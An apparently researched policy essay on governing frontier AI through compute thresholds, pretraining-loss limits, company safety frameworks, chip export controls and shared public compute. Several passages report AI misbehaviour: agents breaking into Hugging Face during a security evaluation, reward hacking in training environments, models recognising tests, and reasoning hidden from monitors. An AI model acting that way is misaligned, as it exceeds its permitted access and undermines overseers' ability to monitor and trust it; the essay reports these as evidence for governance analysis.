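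Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor stand-in for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the link between compute and risk weakens as algorithms improve, but they expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They think Hooker gives too little weight to the purpose of a filter. If it picks out a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing.

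That answer is convincing for harmless models above the line but much less so for dangerous ones below it, which never reach the second stage and so never get the tests that would reveal the danger. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating models based on their capabilities, but somebody first has to notice what a model can do. McCandlish cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. McCandlish says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the incident outside regulation.

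A separate threshold for a dangerous field can be much lower without covering the whole industry. President Biden's threshold for biological models, for example, was 10^23 operations. The larger version of Evo 2 took more than 20 times that much, but only about a fifth of the EU's general threshold. The early version of AlphaFold took only a thousandth of Biden's threshold, so even a low threshold doesn't remove the need to look at what a biological model was trained to do.

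### Which operations count?

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used for pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much, and at most about 14 per cent among the large models they knew of. It could still improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, and recalculating the total after each round seemed impractical.

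Reinforcement learning has made that advice harder to follow. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The compute used to train models to reason was later growing about tenfold every three to five months. Reflection AI's Beam shows how much it can matter whether a rule counts that compute. Its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. If its 10,500 chips averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second during the four weeks of reinforcement learning, that stage took another 10^25 FLOP. That would put the total above the threshold, but chips often run less efficiently in reinforcement learning, so the true total could be much lower.

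An operation in one stage can also improve a model far more than an operation in another. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. On a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77 per cent and GPT-4o scored 48, partly because o1 could use more compute for each answer. Epoch AI judges that using the same amount of extra training compute on pre-training would have made almost no difference. A law that adds up operations would treat the two models as nearly identical.

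A developer can also reduce the compute that counts toward a threshold by distilling a larger model into a smaller one, because most rules count only the smaller model's own training run. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can't easily evade a compute threshold, because training with fewer operations generally produces a weaker model. That argument applies much less to a developer who can use somebody else's model to train their own than to one who has to start from scratch.

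A model can also gain capabilities after training. With a web browser and programming tools, it can do more than it could without them, and AISI's tests on The Last Ones showed that whether an attack succeeds can depend on how much compute the model uses at inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules that assumed better models would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. Legislators could count inference compute as well, but the developer doesn't control how much compute people later use to run the model.

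Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds, since new capabilities will probably keep appearing among the developers who spend the most. This supports using compute to identify the leaders, but it offers little help with a follower who reproduces a known dangerous capability with little compute.

### Limits on loss instead of compute

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether companies should limit a model's measured performance instead. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure. It is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

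perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones.

Pachocki proposed "common limits" that companies would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In the passage, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

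Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss doesn't need adjusting when pre-training becomes more efficient. It still applies to a follower that reaches it with a hundredth of the leader's operations. Loss can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins, so a company could stop before giving the model more dangerous skills.

OpenAI's published figures suggest that such a limit could apply soon. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November at 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half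 months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old rate. But the measurements come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. An internal model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.225. These losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's much higher ones, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. A common limit would require a common test and a correction for this difference.

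Kaplan sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can rank models wrongly, as OpenAI's figures show. The table uses the AECI scores that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

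Models that stay within a fixed limit on loss therefore also become more capable over time, though more slowly than models overall. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies followed the same pattern, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training might put much more effort into the later stages.

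Kaplan also worries that companies could too easily make loss look worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, and a developer could raise it by changing the training objective or the final learning rate without harming the finished product. To make a model look worse on capability tests, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of training a model never to produce the letter Z, which would give it infinite perplexity on ordinary text without making it much less capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a new training objective was an honest improvement or an evasion.

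Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training could make models more dangerous by pushing companies to use more reinforcement learning on weaker base models. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers want. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger pre-training misbehaved less. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Kaplan acknowledges, too, that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which is one of Pachocki's worries.

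Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit as a start, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it. They worry more about an "overhang" of better algorithms that companies keep finding but don't use. A company that breaks the agreement can then apply them all at once, and a thief who steals them can catch up quickly. So they would also prefer to restrict research on such algorithms.

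A limit that only the leaders accept would also reduce their lead. Other developers could reach the same loss, and those who hadn't signed could go past it. If the leaders stopped at the limit for longer than the average lag of open-weight models, currently about four months, they might lose the head start that defenders have used to repair software. The leaders would still have more chips for running models and research. Whether the pause was worthwhile would depend on what they learned about monitoring during it and on whether followers joined the agreement.

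Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and also measuring the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees would test internal models, and companies would wait some days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of computing operations does, but they require far more access and cooperation, which regulators are more likely to get from a few large companies than from every company behind them.

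### Leaders below the legal line

When Anthropic published its loss curve, it also disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more, according to a reply to backslashN's post. Even so, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. The company would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating training data.

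California's threshold could then miss leaders as well as followers. A company that had trained one model above the threshold would still have some duties as a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish SB 53's report for a strong new model below it. A revenue test would still identify a company like Anthropic, but not a small company that published an equally capable model.

The disclosure also makes international agreements harder to verify. backslashN points to one plan that would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. At the chip speed assumed earlier, completing 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,000 chips, while 10^25 takes about 3,200 and 2.8 × 10^24 takes about 900. Inspectors would find a site with 900 chips much harder to distinguish from an ordinary data centre.

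### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies try to avoid these problems in their own safety frameworks by testing what a model can do. A company describes a route to severe harm, decides what ability would make that harm much more likely, and commits to safeguards once a model has that ability. The threshold is the same whether training the model took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

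OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. "Critical" capability could open new routes, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. Because defences improve, even this threshold depends partly on what others do.

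A framework's effectiveness depends on the quality of its tests and the company's willingness to act on the results. In 2025, the companies cautiously treated some of their models as biologically dangerous before they had firm proof. A framework also binds only the company that wrote it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, but lets each company set its own thresholds.

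### When a rival has already released the capability

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparable model without them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows this only if OpenAI judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision, which committed the company to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta's 2025 framework built the comparison into the threshold by reserving its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

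The reasoning behind these clauses concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose that an attacker succeeds with probability q using the best model already available, and with probability p using a new one. The absolute risk from an attacker who uses the new model is p, but the release adds only

p − q

If q is 10 per cent and p is 12 per cent, the release adds 2 percentage points. If the older model is free to download, safeguards on an equally capable new one do little to stop the attacker. But the safeguards may stop a security team from finding flaws in its own software, or a biologist from getting help with legitimate work. A company that holds back alone could also lose customers to less cautious rivals, and with those customers the money it needs to stay at the frontier.

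But the baseline rises with every release. If the next developer publishes a model that gives attackers a 14 per cent chance, it too adds only 2 points. After ten such releases the chance has gone from 10 to 30 per cent, though no developer has added more than 2 points. An absolute threshold at 20 per cent would have stopped the process halfway. A company with a strong commercial reason to release its model also has a reason to judge a competitor's model comparable, and tests of general ability can miss differences in the skill that matters to an attacker.

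OpenAI limits this effect with the condition that its own safeguards remain stronger than its rival's. If every company adopted this condition, the one with the weakest safeguards could never use the clause. But a developer with no framework can still set the level of safeguards that everyone else has to exceed.

The argument from marginal risk is strongest when the older model has the same dangerous capability and its weights are public, because nobody can take them back. The argument is much weaker when the older model is a rival's and is available only through an API, since the rival could still add safeguards. Even when the older model's weights are public, a second model may be cheaper to run or easier for a novice to use, and so give more people access to the capability.

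California's definition of catastrophic risk allows a narrower comparison. It excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the broad category that includes large language models. A developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's model. As a result, the legal baseline doesn't rise when developers release a series of models that each reveal slightly more than the last.

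## Do export controls and shared compute change thresholds or leads?

Laws like the EU's AI Act take the distribution of compute as given and impose duties based on it, but governments can also try to change the distribution. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips to hold back a rival, and it gives researchers outside the big companies time on shared computers to help many small actors. How well either policy works depends on whether the actors it targets need a fixed level of ability or need to keep up with the leaders.

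### From buying chips to renting them

The American controls began in October 2022. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists their first aim as cutting off China's AI and supercomputing industries from high-end chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the early rules let Chinese developers make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and relied too heavily on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could adjust. In November 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for advanced chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

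Chinese developers could still rent chips. A company in Beijing, for example, could sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia and send its training jobs there over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called such remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, summed across sites networked to work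 as one. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Evo 2, that many chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in three months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations two years earlier would need only slightly more than this. The limit is therefore low enough to restrict today's large training runs, but developers will eventually be able to reproduce the capabilities from those runs without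 exceeding it.

Ten months earlier, BIS had loosened the controls on certain commercially available AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200. It began to judge licence applications for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under one condition, described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the computing performance exported must not exceed half of what American customers receive. Because this limit is relative, permitted exports double if American purchases double. The condition therefore preserves an American lead in those shipments but sets no fixed ceiling on what a Chinese developer can train.

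### What a larger gap in compute does

Export controls rest on the assumption that limiting a rival's compute will limit its capabilities over the long term. Fogelson and colleagues argue that this holds only for some capabilities. Controls only delay a rival on capabilities that have a ceiling, because a rival that keeps improving eventually catches up. If further improvement always has value, controls can sustain a gap for as long as they remain in place.

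The earlier formula for a follower's wait gives the length of the delay. If a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute and its own compute stays the same, algorithms that become a times as efficient each year make up the difference after

t = ln(k) / ln(a)

years. A sixfold disadvantage costs a year when algorithms improve sixfold a year. Doubling it to twelvefold adds less than five months.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects American and Chinese compute under two policies: a looser one, in which American cloud companies rent compute to Chinese customers, and strict enforcement against smuggling, remote access and H200 sales. The projected American advantage in 2027 is 6:1 under the looser policy and 12:1 under strict enforcement. By 2030, the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make. The last column applies the formula to Rhodium's ratios,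 assuming algorithms improve sixfold each year.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | American advantage in compute, 2030 | Delay before China reaches a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Strong | 3 to 1 | 7 months |
| Looser | Weak | 5 to 1 | 11 months |
| Strict | Strong | 5 to 1 | 11 months |
| Strict | Weak | 17 to 1 | 19 months |

Across the whole range of outcomes, the date of reaching a fixed capability varies by about a year, or by about 19 months with threefold progress in algorithms. These figures are rough because no single developer has all of its country's compute and followers can also copy models.

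The lead changes more, but by how much depends on how it is measured. With 17 times the compute, American companies could run 17 times as many copies of the same model, compared with three times as many in the first row. Their advantage in the quality of a single model would be much smaller. On the MIT researchers' loss curve, a steady 17-fold compute advantage makes the time horizon about 1.6 times as long, and a threefold advantage makes it 1.2 times as long.

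A delay of a year could still matter a lot if AI soon takes over AI research. Rhodium describes this as the main argument of Anthropic and others who want tighter controls. They believe the United States has a short time to use its compute lead and can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, see automated research as one more step in ordinary progress and argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. AFP's report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), supports part of each argument. The experts it cites expect the curbs to reduce access in the short term and to strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop advanced chips.

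Rhodium projects that strong Chinese chip production would reduce the American advantage to 5 to 1 even under strict enforcement, which is no better for the United States than the looser policy with weak Chinese production. If strict controls cause the stronger production, they may gain the United States little by 2030. But if China would have built up its chip industry anyway, the controls still help, because the American advantage would be only 3 to 1 under the looser policy.

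### What has happened to Chinese developers

The new rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects on models. The best evidence so far comes from industry insiders. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. This is a worst-case forecast from a company that would like looser controls.

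A longer interval between releases would increase a developer's lag more late in each cycle than at the start. If each of its models comes out four months behind the frontier and it releases one every six months, the developer is 10 months behind just before its next release and seven months behind on average. If it releases one every 12 months, those figures rise to 16 and 10 months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the three extra months of average lag would make the ratio of the frontier's time horizon to the developer's 1.8 times as large. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce the effect of the longer interval.

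The longer interval delays a fixed capability only if that capability would have arrived with a release that the company now has to postpone. The delay could be six months or more, but it would happen only once.

Zhipu is also late with GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation and says the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size. If so, a shortage of compute has slowed Zhipu's largest model but hasn't stopped the company's progress.

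Estimates of how far China is behind vary widely. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* estimates that China's best models are several months or more behind, and notes that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese founders put the country roughly two years behind because it is short of compute. Founders who want more government support have a reason to emphasise the shortage. Still, China could be two years behind in compute but less far behind in released models if its developers can learn from American ones.

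Some restricted chips also reached China despite earlier controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the Nvidia chips among them draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Part of the evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China, though some of those servers are not restricted. The paper also points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

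If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts can power 750,000 chips. Kimi K3 probably took 2,000 to 3,000 chips to train, or at most 0.4 per cent of that. If a country wanted 750,000 chips, a control that stopped nine-tenths of them would greatly reduce the number of models it could run but still leave far more chips than one such training run requires. Controls need almost perfect enforcement to keep a rival from reaching a threshold, but not to preserve a lead.

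CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, despite its much smaller total supply, because it can concentrate them on one run. But the paper expects that, on current trends, training one frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030. If so, China will need far more chips to train frontier models at all.

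The next year should provide better evidence. If the controls work as intended, Chinese developers that relied on rented chips should fall further behind after February 2027, and those with their own chips should be less affected. If every Chinese developer slows down equally, the campaign against distillation may be the cause. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the controls and the campaign as affecting the companies at the same time, which will make their effects hard to separate. If the lag stayed at four months while the compute gap doubled, that would suggest that compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe, or that Chinese developers are still getting the chips.

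### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, and the final run took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of a Llama model that was no better. Critics of export controls see V3 as proof that the controls fail. They argue that controls gave DeepSeek a reason to find ways to save compute, and that it then published a model anyone could use. Just Security argues more broadly that controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI once open weights and worldwide developer communities have spread innovation.

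Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek still used American chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with the first controls. DeepSeek therefore benefited from the weakness that CSIS identified in those rules, and the US government restricted the H800 too in 2023. The final training run also does not include the experiments that made DeepSeek's efficient design possible.

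DeepSeek's later models strengthen this reply. Training starts from random numbers, and how a chip generates them depends on its number of processor cores. Traces of these numbers remain in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched published weights for such traces and found that both versions of DeepSeek's V4 (April 2026) and Kimi K3 match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a licence for export to China. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it. It identifies the type of chip that created the initial weights, which probably also did the training, but it cannot show where the chips were or whether anybody broke the law.

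DeepSeek acts as though a lack of chips still limits it. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start deliveries in late 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

Both readings are partly right. V3 is good evidence that a developer with limited compute can reach a level that one with more compute reached a few months earlier. It is weak evidence about whether that developer can get ahead or run its models on the same scale. DeepSeek's move to Blackwell shows that it wanted better chips, but not how much worse V4 would have been on older ones. Zhipu provides a partial comparison. The newest Zhipu models that Unemployment Labs could read matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips, yet GLM-5.3 was the open model that learned to build complete exploits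 in August. Apparently, crossing that threshold did not require Blackwell chips.

### Models that are already public

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The remote-access rule took effect almost four months later, so even perfect enforcement would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

Chip controls can still matter after a model is published, because a company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers, run fewer copies and improve the model more slowly. These limits may not hinder someone who needs the model to do one dangerous thing, because a single attempt takes little compute.

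The United States has also tried to control the models themselves. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Lawfare notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day for anyone to download. The order protected a lead for a time by keeping foreigners away from the strongest models, but they could still get any capability that GLM-5.2 had. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, which have to come before publication.

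In November, BIS also removed the export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

Chip controls may even encourage developers to publish model weights. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can let them run the model on their own machines. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as partly a way to offset its compute deficit. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, leaves open whether China chose this strategy or had to adopt it. If the chip shortage is a major reason for the strategy, controls delay dangerous capabilities in China but give more people access to them when they arrive. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to require security reviews for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones in China, which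 may limit this effect.

### A public computer next to a private one

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to share compute. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024, with computers from government agencies and donations from companies. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put its initial capacity at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 5,000 H100s. One ageing supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5 per cent of that. Most of the machines were available for only part of the year, and many were already nearly full with other work.

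At the time, Meta planned to buy 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and the pilot's capacity of 5,000 H100 equivalents was about 1.4 per cent of that. OpenAI now has about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, of which 5,000 is 0.3 per cent. Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the world must have more than 3.4 million H100 equivalents, and the pilot's original capacity would be less than 0.15 per cent of the total. NSF has added resources since 2024, but even a tenfold increase would leave the share below 2 per cent.

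This capacity is small, but it is large compared with many past training runs. The table shows how long each run would take using all the chips, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The time for DeepSeek's V3 is instead its GPU-hours divided by the number of chips.

| Training run | Size | On 5,000 H100s | On 1.7 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 operations | 1.7 days | 7 minutes |
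| Evo 2, larger version | 2.2 × 10^24 operations | 13 days | 54 minutes |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 2.8 million GPU-hours | 23 days | 1.6 hours |
| A run at the EU's threshold | 10^25 operations | 58 days | 4 hours |
| A run at California's threshold | 10^26 operations | 19 months | 41 hours |

Nobody could link all of these chips this efficiently, and OpenAI needs most of its own for other work. The ratio between the last two columns is 340 to 1 in every row, but the public machines would need only weeks to train models that were at or near the frontier a few years ago. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, then in two years 5,000 H100s would need about 16 days to train a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

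Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) reports that the cloud company gave NAIRR a million hours on H100s. That is more than a third of the hours DeepSeek needed for V3's final training run, but OpenAI's chips together run for a million hours every 35 minutes.

### Does wider access check the leaders?

The case for sharing compute is strongest for work that needs only a certain amount of it, such as testing other people's models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a NAIRR project in which a Cornell University team built a simulated environment where AI systems tie and untie knots. The systems handled simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex. The team did not need a frontier developer's budget to find this weakness. An independent group could check a company's safety claims in the same way if the company gave it access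 to the model.

Defenders can also do a lot with modest amounts of computing power. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, Voltage Park's donation was worth $2 million, which would pay for almost 12,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy at the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Hospitals or water companies could have their own networks tested many times over, though they would still need to repair the weaknesses found. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for abandoning export controls that do not achieve their aims.

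Sharing compute is much less promising as a way to create rivals to the dominant firms. Matching OpenAI's chips would take 340 programmes of the pilot's original size, all working together. A hundred groups with 5,000 H100s each would have 500,000 in total, enough to matter if they could combine them, but each group working alone would still be behind OpenAI by 340 to 1. NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent programme for researchers, start-ups and small businesses, which could help new firms in narrow fields where a good enough model will do.

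Fogelson and colleagues explain that the remaining gap could give the leaders power where unbounded performance is valuable. The owners of compute can then keep control of capabilities that nobody else has, set the terms on which others may use them, and take much of the profit. Supporters of distributed compute can reasonably answer that a check on power does not always require equality. A court, a newspaper or an opposition party may need only a model good enough to examine what a government or company is doing. But in a direct contest, such as defending a network against the leader's own model, the difference in compute would still matter.

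More actors also bring more chances of misuse. If each of 100 groups has a 1 per cent chance of misusing its compute or letting a criminal take it over, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. The groups' compute is combined only if they cooperate, but a single failure can be enough to cause harm. Fogelson and colleagues raise the same problem for AI systems that might act against their users' interests. Having many capable systems is dangerous if one such system could cause a catastrophe, but it may make everyone safer if good systems can together contain a bad one.

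The risk added by public compute depends on what people can already get. Public compute adds little to the danger from a hacking model that is free to download and costs a few dollars to run. It could add more in biology, where some potentially dangerous models are cheap to train and nobody has published the weights. If NAIRR had divided 5,000 H100s equally among 500 projects, each project could have performed about 1.3 × 10^23 operations in a year, which is above President Biden's reporting threshold of 10^23 for biological models. However, researchers have to apply for time on these machines, so the operators can refuse or stop a worrying project, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

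Records of how people use public compute would help settle the argument over wider access. The case for it would be stronger if users repeatedly found faults that companies had missed, or software flaws that defenders then fixed, or if a new firm started on public machines and won customers from an established one. The case would be weaker if users built dangerous models that they could not have downloaded or trained on rented chips, or if most of the benefits came from access to existing models rather than from the extra compute.
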